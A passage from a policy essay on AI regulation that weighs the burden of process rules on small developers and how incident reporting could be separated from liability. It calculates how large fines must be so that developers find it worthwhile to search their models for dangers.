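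Casper and colleagues answer the objection that their proposed process rules are burdensome by pointing out that the major developers have already promised to do much of what the rules require. This answer is less convincing for small firms, because a registration form costs little to fill in but a month of expert testing could be more than they can afford. Large companies might even welcome the expense. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, has accused large companies of trying to shape the industry's rules.

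The draft would reduce this burden by applying only to models that could plausibly cause severe harm, and by giving small developers free access to shared tests. Fees could rise with revenue. The draft would not exempt a small company with a highly dangerous model, because a company's size does not limit the damage its model could do.

Constant revision may also reward developers for not looking for problems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies against writing down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. They want developers to be required to keep such records, and courts to be able to compare them across companies. Aviation suggests a different remedy. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes an argument for separating incident reports from legal liability, so that people are less afraid to report. The two ideas are compatible if the law protects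 a developer that promptly reports a problem and penalises one that hides it or fails to do a required search.

The penalty has to be large enough to change a developer's decision about whether to search. Suppose a search costs $2 million and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a danger that would cost $50 million to correct. The expected cost of searching is $12 million. A developer that does not search pays nothing unless an outsider finds the danger, in which case it pays for the correction and a fine. If outsiders would find half of such dangers, the fine must exceed $70 million to make searching cheaper. If they would find only one in ten, it must exceed $550 million.

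The risk of lawsuits and reputational damage would also encourage a developer to look, so a smaller fine might be enough. Even so, California's $1 million maximum would add little incentive. The European maximum, $600 million in the earlier example, would be enough in both cases if the developer expected the Commission to impose it.
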